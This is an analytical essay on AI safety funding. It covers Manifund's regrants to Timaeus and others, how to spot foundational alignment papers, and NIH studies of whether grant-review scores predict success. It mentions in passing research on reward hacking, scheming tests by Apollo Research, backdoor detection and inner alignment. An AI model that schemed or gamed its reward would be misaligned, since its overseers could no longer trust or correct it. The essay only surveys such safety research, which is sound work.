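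Manifund (2025) advises regrantors to keep their grants "local, small & fast". A local grant goes to someone whom the regrantor knows through their own work and whom larger funders have probably not noticed. Manifund also wants regrantors to judge people more than projects, and it chooses regrantors the same way, looking for a record of being early and right.

Manifund has not always required such a record. When the programme launched, a commenter objected that Rachel Weinberg, who had built much of the site and was married to Austin Chen, was too inexperienced to give away $50,000. Chen replied that the budget was mainly for the couple to test their own product. Weinberg soon became one of the first backers of Timaeus, the grant Manifund is now proudest of. A rule requiring grantmaking experience would have excluded her, although one good choice made alongside three other people is weak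 evidence of her judgement in general.

### What Timaeus proposed

Timaeus began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) had set out in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Developmental interpretability studies a model while it is still learning, whereas most interpretability research studies finished models. Although training changes a network in many small steps, the team thought that the important structures inside it form during phase transitions, which are fairly sudden changes in how it computes. If so, researchers could look for new structures as they appear, which might make very large models easier to understand.

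The mathematics came from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights produce the same behaviour. Its local learning coefficient reflects how far the weights can change before the model behaves differently. The coefficient can change a lot during training even when the model's error rate hardly does, so it may reveal a reorganisation that the usual measurements miss.

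In the Manifund proposal, the team planned to look for phase transitions in small models that researchers already partly understood, and to compare what formed at each transition with the structures in the finished model. They would submit the results as papers and privately assess whether the work could help someone build more powerful AI. They expected the agenda to yield concrete new alignment techniques within two years and to become one of the field's main branches. They had no other funding yet.

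### What the regrantors knew

Four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,200. The largest share came from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. Manifund's first review, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), called this an ideal case for regranting because a donor can find out that Hubinger is a good researcher, but only someone like him knows which of his former students are worth betting on.

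Richardson also listed signs of promise in the proposal itself. Hardly anyone had applied singular learning theory to alignment, and the team had thought the idea through and had a solid six-month plan. The idea was "big if true", meaning that it was unlikely to work in its strongest form but would be valuable if it did. The team also had relevant experience, including a summit on the subject with about 140 participants online and 40 in person.

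But Richardson wrote this in 2025, after Timaeus had raised far more money, and he admitted he was not well placed to judge the agenda's chances. The reasons Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, gave in 2023 are better evidence of what a grantmaker could see at the time. Kidd had watched Hoogland do impressive research at MATS and respond well to criticism. He thought the agenda could give physicists and mathematicians a way into alignment, and he had heard that the team needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. A single paper would cost about $40,000, so he gave $20,000 and encouraged someone else to pay the other half.

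Kidd had read several of the team's posts and watched several talks but still felt he did not entirely grasp the research direction. He relied partly on endorsements from other researchers, including Hubinger. Richardson treats support from several regrantors as extra evidence that a proposal is good, but at least one of the four regrantors here was relying partly on another's endorsement. Hubinger had also become an adviser to the group by the time Timaeus announced its launch that October.

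Hubinger's experience of working with Hoogland probably did more to get the project funded than anything in the proposal. Such experience is much rarer than applications that are novel, well planned and potentially important. It would be difficult to include in a scoring rule, because the value of a mentor's opinion depends on how good the mentor is.

### From $143,200 to $160 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023. In 2024 the group asked donors on Manifund for another $670,000 to apply its methods to practical safety problems and eventually got $80,680. Manifund says Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists the smaller grant as $1,557,000 for operating expenses.

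In June 2026 Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, a nonprofit that seeks principled reasons to expect an AI system to be safe before anyone trains it. Resolution plans to pursue several kinds of theory at once, use AI to automate much of the research, and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, announced in the second week of July (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026), is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

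### The 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) worked out what the first grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, for a multiple of about 53. The regrantors' $143,000 would then have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund says it has spent on regranting in total.

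The 20% is a guess. Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus, so counting founders would give Timaeus at least half the credit. Manifund chose a lower figure because much of the credit may belong to Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK institute. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" and doesn't mention Timaeus, so even 20% may be too high.

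| Share credited to Timaeus | Amount | Return | Value of the regrantors' $143,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8 million | 13-fold | $1.9 million |
| 14% | $22.4 million | 37-fold | $5.3 million |
| 20% | $32 million | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| 50% | $80 million | 133-fold | $19.1 million |

To repay the whole $5.2 million, the regrantors' money has to grow about 36-fold. That requires a credit of about $21.8 million (36.3 × $599,700), just under 14% of the grant.

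Other choices matter nearly as much. On the $108 million base alone, a 20% share gives a 36-fold return and a $5.16 million stake, almost exactly the cost of the programme. Manifund also assumed that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year, but did not account for the dilution of early investors' stakes when a start-up issues new shares. If new investors had bought a fifth of Timaeus in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first backers would have kept 0.8³, or 51%, of their original share. Their return would drop to about 27-fold and their stake to $3.9 million.

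Some of the growth also has little to do with Timaeus. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and is on track for more than $1 billion this year. A grantee that grew only as fast as that budget would show a sixfold return in two years.

A start-up investor owns part of the company even if someone else would have invested instead, but a donor's impact depends on what would have happened without the grant. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding without Manifund, but several months later than it did. If there was a 10% chance that the group would never have got going without the regrants, they made a difference of 10% of $32 million, or $3.2 million, plus the value of the head start. That $3.2 million would be an excellent result, at 22 times the cost of the regrants, but it would not cover the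 cost of the whole programme.

### What later funding measures

All these figures count money going into research. They show how strongly later funders agreed with the first ones, not how much anyone learned about making AI safe. Open Philanthropy supported Timaeus in January 2025 because its work "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment", according to the grant note in Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. The regrantors had much the same hope for future results in 2023.

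The scientific results are more modest than the funding. Timaeus reported in its later proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that it had found phase transitions in simple models. Larger models did not change as sharply, but the local learning coefficient still revealed hidden stages in their training. Richardson wrote that the agenda's key insight seemed to have been validated, which fits the results for simple models better than those for larger ones.

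Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI and informally advised Timaeus, praised the team's work but did not understand the theory well enough to say whether the approach would succeed. He had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain very little. He expected the team to notice if this one was a dead end and move on to something useful.

Hoogland's final report on the 2024 proposal, from August 2026, covers four practical projects. Timaeus did not build its planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, though someone else completed a similar project using a related method. It never did the planned study of jailbreaks, and it left its project on new safety tests unpublished, although some of the ideas went into another paper. The last project became a position paper and led to further research. Timaeus had received only 12%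 of the money it asked for, so these results are weak evidence against the agenda. But Resolution wrote in its launch announcement that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory, a group that includes Timaeus, had yet managed to affect how deep learning works at the largest scale.

Later funding is also partly a result of the first grant. Hoogland was fairly sure that Manifund's public support had helped him raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and Manifund agrees that the regrantors' comments probably helped. If funders take cues from one another, a project can keep attracting money without producing new evidence that it works.

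Manifund argues that the measure would improve donors' incentives. At present, someone who makes a great early donation gains little influence from it. Start-up investors race to back a promising company, whereas donors tend to wait, hoping someone else will pay, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". Counting later funding would reward whoever gave first, even if a larger funder eventually paid for most of the work.

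The measure is also usually public, expressed in dollars, and available within a few years, long before anyone can tell whether a research agenda reduced the danger from AI. A funder considering a $2 million grant knows more about a project than its first backers did. But investors in a start-up eventually learn from its profits or losses whether they were right, while mistaken enthusiasm for an alignment agenda can last much longer.

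### Paying early donors for being right

Manifund would like to create an impact market, in which early donors hold a stake in the good a project does and can later sell it to another funder. In such a market, the regrantors who backed Timaeus might have sold their stake when Resolution was founded and spent the money on new projects. When the regranting programme launched in 2023, a commenter who had worked with the Long-Term Future Fund was unenthusiastic about such schemes and preferred ordinary grantmaking.

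In the discussion of Manifund's post, another commenter suggested repaying early donors. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, $50,000 of that would go back to the small funder. Small funders currently have a reason to avoid projects that a large funder would support anyway. Under this proposal, they would seek out those projects and get them started sooner. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already makes speculation grants on a similar principle, and Lightcone Commons seems to be planning a version that refills early funders' budgets but does not enlarge them by default.

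Repayment at cost rewards steady agreement with large funders more than it rewards finding hits. A small funder who recovers 20% of its money each time can turn $1 million into $1.25 million of grants, but it gets the same $50,000 back whether it funded a modest success or the next Timaeus. An impact market would pay far more for the hit, but it would also reward luck, since a regrantor with one spectacular result could end up controlling most of the money. Under either system, if the payout depends on later grants, early donors have to predict what Coefficient Giving will like. That would discourage them from funding good work that large funders persistently misjudge, and funding such work is a large part of the reason for having independent donors.

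Manifund already uses a milder version, in which it can give successful regrantors larger budgets. In *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), Manifund says it hopes to tie future money more closely to good past decisions. People still decide which grants were good, so they could reward an important result that no large funder had noticed.

### The other successes

Manifund (2026) lists several other successes. Manifund gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, in July 2023. Neuronpedia started as a game about interpreting AI models and became a set of open-source tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Bloom released a widely used software library for taking apart a model's internal representations, and he now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

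Neither result was in the original plan. In his progress report on Manifund, Bloom wrote that his funded research had gone more slowly than expected and he couldn't claim to have advanced the field much. He then asked his two main funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, a new technique for finding human-readable concepts inside a model, and they agreed. An evaluator comparing his results with the proposal at that point would have called the grant a disappointment. The case supports Manifund's advice to bet on people and shows how much a project's grade depends on when someone evaluates it.

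Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 in January 2024 to a PhD student and an undergraduate who were writing test questions about dangerous knowledge. Their roughly 3,600 questions became the WMDP benchmark, a standard test in research on unlearning, which tries to remove selected knowledge from trained models. Other researchers' use of the benchmark is better evidence of scientific value than a later grant would be, though it doesn't show that unlearning makes models safe.

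Apollo Research got $335,000 from three regrantors in late 2023. It has since built early tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund finds this case less exciting because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund bases its estimate of a tenfold return on a start-up investment of about $20 million in Apollo this year. But investors may value a company because they expect it to make money, so their investment is even weaker evidence of Apollo's contribution to safety than a philanthropic grant would be.

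Manifund also lists a $7,200 grant for the philosopher Rob Long, who later founded Eleos AI, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Eleos has raised more than $2 million, about 280 times the grant. Ratios like this can be very large when the first grant is very small.

### Poor fits and warning signs

In his 2025 review, Richardson also discussed three grants he thought were poor fits for regranting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who previously worked at OpenAI, gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, for a confidential new benchmark. Richardson disliked how little the public could learn about the benchmark and worried that it might help companies build more capable models. Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Frontiers, a publication run by his own organisation. Regranting is meant to use an expert's ability to find other people, and a donor who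 admires Hendrycks's organisation could give to it directly. Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group working on risk management, which Richardson feared was growing faster than its leaders could handle.

Chen added that these were not necessarily bad grants, and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. He was concerned that regranting had made little difference to them. He saw four warning signs: a grant of $100,000 or more, an established recipient with plenty of money, a single regrantor, and a regrantor who was extraordinarily busy.

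Hendrycks disputed the choice of AI Frontiers, which had launched only two weeks before the review. He thought WMDP would be a better example because it was a similar grant that had had more time to produce results. The 2026 review supports him, since Manifund listed WMDP as one of its best grants. Gleave also defended SaferAI. He thought it was one of very few policy groups in the European Union that had made any progress, and it could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

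| Grant | Amount | Regrantors | Money from elsewhere | Manifund's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | Four | None at first | Success |
| WMDP | $190,000 | One | Not stated | Success |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Three | $2 million | Success |
| Epoch AI benchmark | $200,000 | One | Significant | Poor fit |
| AI Frontiers | $250,000 | One | Run by an established organisation | Poor fit |
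| SaferAI | $100,000 | One | Several funders | Poor fit |

The warning signs would not separate these successes from the poor fits. WMDP was a large grant from a single, busy regrantor, and Apollo was a large grant to an organisation that already had money. Rejecting every grant with two of the signs would have excluded both. Chen warned against applying the signs mechanically, partly because good organisations can sometimes use extra money better than new ones. He also noted that most regrants come from a single regrantor, so that sign would apply to most of the programme's grants.

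### What a few chosen successes can show

Manifund argues that a few successes are enough to justify a hits-based programme. This is sound in principle, but it requires that the successes did real good, that the grants caused that good, and that the other grants did not do comparable harm. It is uncertain whether the Timaeus grant meets the first two conditions, and Richardson's worry about the Epoch benchmark concerns the third.

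The successes show that regrantors sometimes find good people before large funders do, and that a small sum can arrive when it matters, but they can't show how often this happens. The 2026 list covers about seven of the 201 projects, and many of the 201 started too recently to judge. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped choose the list by ranking the past grants, and Manifund used the top five and the eighth. A ranking like that probably favours grantees who became well known.

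The list also can't show which markers predict success, because the projects that achieved little may have been just as novel and well planned. Manifund is unusually well placed to check, since the proposals and the regrantors' reasons for more than 190 other projects are already public. Someone could score all the projects for a mentor's support, novelty and a clear plan before looking at the results, then compare the scores with the outcomes.

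## Traits of alignment papers later called foundational

Papers leave a fuller public record than grants do, and some alignment papers are old enough that other researchers have built on them or abandoned them. Later researchers often treat five papers, published between 2016 and 2023, as starting points. Here, a hit is a paper that many other researchers built their own work on. This measures influence, which may be quite different from how much safer the paper made AI.

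### The five papers

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, divided the accidents that machine learning systems might cause into five research problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted), oversight when people can check only some of a system's work, safe exploration, and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary cleaning robot and suggested experiments that researchers could start straight away. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the robot to explain AI safety.

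In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained AI agents on people's choices between short video clips, so nobody had to write the goal as a formula. They showed that this worked with modern neural networks and took little human time. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, credits Christiano and colleagues with the framework. AI companies later used the same approach to turn language models into assistants.

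In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped people could then supervise systems far more capable than themselves, because lying would be harder than refuting a lie. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits them with introducing this kind of debate, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version of it.

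In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what happens if training produces a mesa-optimiser, a model that runs its own search. They distinguished outer alignment, training on the right goal, from inner alignment, making sure the trained model pursues that goal. One later reviewer called the work a classic of the alignment literature, but was collaborating with Hubinger and acknowledged probably being biased.

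In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used a small neural network to split a language model's internal activity into parts that people could interpret more easily. They also used these parts to locate the causes of one simple behaviour more precisely than a standard method could. They hoped to provide a foundation for later work. Their paper is the first reference in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), one of many recent attempts to improve the technique.

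Calling a paper a landmark is a judgement about its importance, and so a stronger endorsement than crediting it with a method, which is normal academic practice.

### Who paid for them

| Paper | Authors' affiliations | Support the authors named |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems | Google Brain (3), OpenAI, Stanford, UC Berkeley | Future of Life Institute grant for Christiano; Google Brain |
| Human preferences | DeepMind (3), OpenAI (2), one not given | OpenAI and DeepMind; no grant |
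| Debate | OpenAI (3) | None |
| Learned optimisation | None given | MIRI |
| Sparse autoencoders | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, MATS; donated computing and model credits |

The first three papers list 15 authors, counting repeated names. Most worked at AI laboratories, six at Google Brain or DeepMind and six at OpenAI. The only grant they acknowledged was Christiano's for *Concrete Problems*.

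Some philanthropic money may have paid for the work at OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy announced its general support grant three months before the human preferences paper and 14 months before the debate paper. We can't tell from the papers' acknowledgements whether OpenAI would have done this work anyway, though several of the researchers worked there before the grant and had long been interested in the subject.

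Donors had a clearer role in the other two papers. MIRI supported the work on learned optimisation while receiving general support from Open Philanthropy. The reviewers who assessed MIRI's mathematics in 2016 and 2017 had not been asked about anything like mesa-optimisers. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's preference for giving with few conditions, since a grant tied to the work the reviewers admired might not have paid for this paper.

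Grants were most visible in the work on sparse autoencoders. The Long-Term Future Fund supported one author, Open Philanthropy another, and MATS helped a third. The experiments needed so little computing that the researchers' living costs were probably the main expense. A small funder can easily pay for that kind of project, but it could hardly have competed with Google for the team behind *Concrete Problems*.

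### What an outsider could have seen

Five traits seem like plausible early signs of an influential paper: a problem stated so that others can work on it, a cheap experiment or formal definition, the authors' track record, early uptake, and disagreement among informed readers.

All five papers stated a problem that others could work on. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Google's announcement of *Concrete Problems*, Olah complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. *Concrete Problems* instead proposed, for example, building a speech recogniser that detects when an unfamiliar accent is making its output unreliable. Hubinger and colleagues used an equally simple example, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it may go to the doors or to whatever is red, and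 no one can tell which from its training record. However, the clarity of these papers is easy to overrate in hindsight, because any problem looks workable after others have worked on it for years.

The papers varied more in their experiments and definitions. *Concrete Problems* suggested experiments but reported none of its own. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser only in words, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser by this definition because it doesn't search for anything.

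Christiano and colleagues had both a formal method and cheap experiments. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning rewards, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. If the clips' total predicted rewards are r₁ and r₂, the estimated probability that a person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73%.

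With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' method came close to ordinary training on eight simulated robotics tasks. It did less well on several Atari games. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the minimum wage.

"AI Safety via Debate" combined a theorem with a small experiment. The theorem models the human judge as an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question. It shows that perfect debaters could lead this judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

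Counting the prime numbers up to a very large limit shows how debate works. Alice states the total and the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They keep dividing the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. In an experiment, two programs argued over handwritten digits by revealing pixels to a classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% when it could see only four pixels. Neither the example nor the experiment shows that people would judge a debate in ordinary language well.

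A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Sparse autoencoders address this by taking a list of numbers x that describes the model's internal activity and rebuilding it from a learned dictionary of features. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction and c lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between them.

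One of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. One feature they found responded almost entirely to apostrophes. They also reported clear weaknesses. In the model's final layer, the features were barely easier to interpret than those from other methods. When they replaced one layer's activity with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

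An outsider would have had reason to notice the first three papers because of their authors' records. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote all three. In a blog post with the same title as the first paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Karnofsky described four of the paper's authors as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. A funder who had simply backed people from this small group would have been connected to three of the five papers, but these people already had employers or other support.

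The other two teams had less established members. Skalse was still an undergraduate when he co-wrote the learned optimisation paper, and none of the sparse autoencoder paper's three lead authors worked at a large AI company. With only five papers, this could be chance, but a rule that required a strong track record might have favoured the researchers who needed a grant least.

Early uptake depended heavily on publicity. Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy promoted *Concrete Problems* on their blogs, and a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website listed coverage by Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review. Within days, Karnofsky recommended the paper as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. His enthusiasm was evidence of the paper's influence, but it wasn't independent evidence, because he was praising his own advisers' work.

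Academic citations would have understated the influence of "Risks from Learned Optimization". One reviewer found only eight, but counted 62 posts on a specialist forum that linked to the paper. Oliver Habryka was using its terms within months of publication. A funder would have had to follow informal discussions to notice this influence.

Grantmakers usually decide what to fund before a paper exists, so they cannot judge it by its final results or uptake. An applicant can instead show past work, a well-stated problem and perhaps a small pilot.

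Informed readers disagreed about two of the papers. Irving and colleagues listed many doubts about their own debate proposal, including that people might judge badly and that training AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They also admitted that their method for checking a simulation failed if the process involved chance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules that cover such processes and require far less computation from the honest debater. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer using debate might argue that a system is safe. The worry about human judges remains, as the title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) shows.

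Researchers disputed the central definition of learned optimisation. Several doubted that neural networks contain anything as distinct as an internal search. Another thought the framework was too narrow and led people to worse research topics, but still considered it a vast improvement on the near-silence before it. Hubinger himself told AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define".

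The other three seem to have drawn less early disagreement, though some doubts may have gone unrecorded. Criticism of *Concrete Problems* came later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original paper's problems with real cases and looks for difficulties that its framework does not adequately address. These papers do not fit Karnofsky's ideal of an approach that few others appreciate very well, but papers that nobody appreciated at first may be less likely to be listed as foundational.

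### Similar papers with less influence

Research on impact measures had most of the same traits. Amodei and colleagues introduced the problem using the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because its objective covers only moving a box. A simple solution is to penalise the distance between the world's current and starting states, but a robot trained this way would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A better version compares the world with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

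Penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings also has odd effects. Empowerment, one standard measure of influence, tracks how precisely an agent can control what happens next. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. The robot might also destroy a vase to remove its own power to break it later.

The problem was clear, the candidate definitions were precise, and researchers soon had small simulated worlds to test them in. Informed readers also disagreed, as the mixed opinions of Turner's 2019 application showed.

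Arb Research's 2025 survey of technical AI safety, which Coefficient Giving funded, estimates that more than 500 people work on post-training, which grew out of learning from human preferences. The survey also has entries for debate and sparse features. In its section on controlling current models, the closest thing to impact measures seems to be satisficing, which means getting AI to aim for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. But Arb admits that the survey mostly captures work already easy to recognise, so it may miss people who study side effects under another name.

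In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", Christiano and colleagues wrote that Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014. The earlier work also had a clear problem, a formal method and cheap experiments, but its tasks were much simpler and it relied on hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort, and they used deep learning methods that had only recently become good enough.

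In 2021, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun used a method similar to sparse autoencoders on language models. They were more famous than Cunningham and colleagues, who published their work on sparse autoencoders two years later. Olshausen had helped to develop the underlying technique in the 1990s, and LeCun is one of the pioneers of deep learning. But Cunningham and colleagues had language models that were unavailable in 2021. They used GPT-4 to describe what each feature responded to and GPT-3.5 to test the description, so they could check many features without reading every example themselves.

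| Work | Clear problem | Experiment or definition | Authors' record | Early uptake | Early disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems | Yes | Suggested experiments | Strong | Yes | Little visible |
| Human preferences | Yes | Both | Strong | Yes, partly by the same authors | Little visible |
| Debate | Yes | Both | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Learned optimisation | Yes | Definition | Mixed | Yes, mostly informal | Yes |
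| Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Both | Mixed | Yes | Little visible |
| Impact measures | Yes | Both | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
| Akrour and colleagues | Yes | Both | Strong | Some | Little visible |
| Yun and colleagues | Yes | Both | Strong | Little visible | Little visible |

The comparison works look much like the five successes. Timing might explain the difference in outcome in two cases, since the later teams had better tools. Timing is not on the list of traits, though, because anyone who knows which version succeeded can find a reason why it came at the right moment.

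A paper's success can also be temporary. According to its full title, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) is a critical survey of whether the method recovers real features and whether those features are useful. In other recent work, researchers favour rival techniques. If researchers concluded that the method was not worth pursuing, the 2023 paper would remain influential, but a funder who cares about safety might no longer call it a hit.

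### Why successes alone cannot show what predicts success

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 alignment papers will be hits, and that 18 of those 20 state their problem clearly. If 60% of the other 980 papers (588) do too, a paper with a clearly stated problem has an 18 in 606 chance of being a hit, or about 3%, compared with a base rate of 2%. If only 20% of the others (196) do, the chance is 18 in 214, or about 8%.

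| Share of other papers with the trait | Chance of a hit with the trait | Chance of a hit without it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The 20 hits are the same in every row, so someone who studied only the hits would find the trait in nine out of ten and could not tell whether it was very useful or worthless. Even in the best case, most papers with the trait fail.

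Five papers are also too few to measure how common a trait is among hits. All five state a clear problem, but there would be about a one in 20 chance of that even if only 55% of hits did. The three comparison works also state clear problems. If they were a random sample of less influential papers, the chance of all three doing so would be about 22% if 60% of such papers had the trait, but less than 1% if 20% did. That would suggest that the trait is a weak sign of a hit. But the three works are closely related to the famous papers, so they were likely to resemble them anyway.

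A clear problem may be rarer among grant applications than among published papers, because vague projects often never produce a paper. If so, the trait would help a grantmaker more than this comparison suggests.

Combining several weak traits could in principle help, though the traits are unlikely to be independent. A trait found in 90% of hits and 60% of other work multiplies the odds of a hit by 1.5. If five such traits were independent, a paper with all of them would have about a 13% chance of being a hit, up from 2%. But well-known authors get attention more easily, so a score that counts both their record and their early uptake partly counts the same advantage twice.

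## Studies of prediction and selection in science and venture funding

Alignment funders have made too few grants with clear results to test their indicators properly. Older funders have scored many thousands of proposals in advance and can check how the ones they funded turned out. Their records show how well early judgements predict success in fields where success is easier to measure than in alignment.

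### Peer-review scores and later citations

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to rank grant applications on a percentile scale, where 0 is best. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these ranks with the results of 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Nintil, a blog that has surveyed research on grant review, starts its case for peer review with this study because it has by far the largest sample.

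Li and Agha compared applicants in the same field and year who had similar publication records, past grants, career stages and institutions. Among these applicants, a panel ranking about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. The panels therefore learned something from the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

The link was stronger for hits, defined by citations. A rank ten percentile points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. Most of this advantage was among the best ranks. Moving from the tenth percentile to nearly zero roughly doubled the expected number of such papers, while moving from the 30th to the 20th made almost no difference.

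In the same data, peer review scores do little to distinguish between good applications. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile rank of 20 or better, since NIH rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, rank explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In pairs of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better rank about 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect rank of zero, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH could identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery.

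The two analyses are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point difference therefore corresponds to about 96 citations, which is large compared with the 128 that the typical grant in the group received. But individual grants varied so widely that a difference of this size barely helps to predict which of two will do better. Some of the gap may come from timing, because papers gathered more citations in later years, when NIH was also funding fewer applications with poor ranks.

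Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, because rejected applications have no results to measure. The figures therefore probably understate how well reviewers can judge the full pool of applications. A score can help screen out hopeless proposals even if it does little to rank the rest, and Fang and colleagues accept that panels can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones.

Experts who read a proposal can learn things that its author's record doesn't show, which is encouraging for alignment funders. But the numbers don't apply to alignment, because NIH had around 200 standing committees, each covering an established area of medicine, whereas Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone qualified to assess MIRI's mathematics. Citations are also a poor measure of success in alignment. They can leave out a paper's influence on informal discussion, as with "Risks from Learned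 Optimization", and a paper can be cited often for making AI more capable even if it doesn't make it safer.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers who disagree about an application cannot all be right, so their level of agreement limits how well any one of them can predict results. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues measured this agreement in 2018 by re-creating NIH's review process, with 43 reviewers in four panels rating 25 applications for cancer research. Two ratings of the same application were, on average, no more alike than ratings of two different applications. NIH had eventually funded all 25, some after revision, so the reviewers were trying to rank proposals that were all fairly good.

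Agreement is usually higher than that, though still modest. The intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. In contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes very high agreement among the experts who assess European Union research fellowships and training networks, even before they discuss a proposal.

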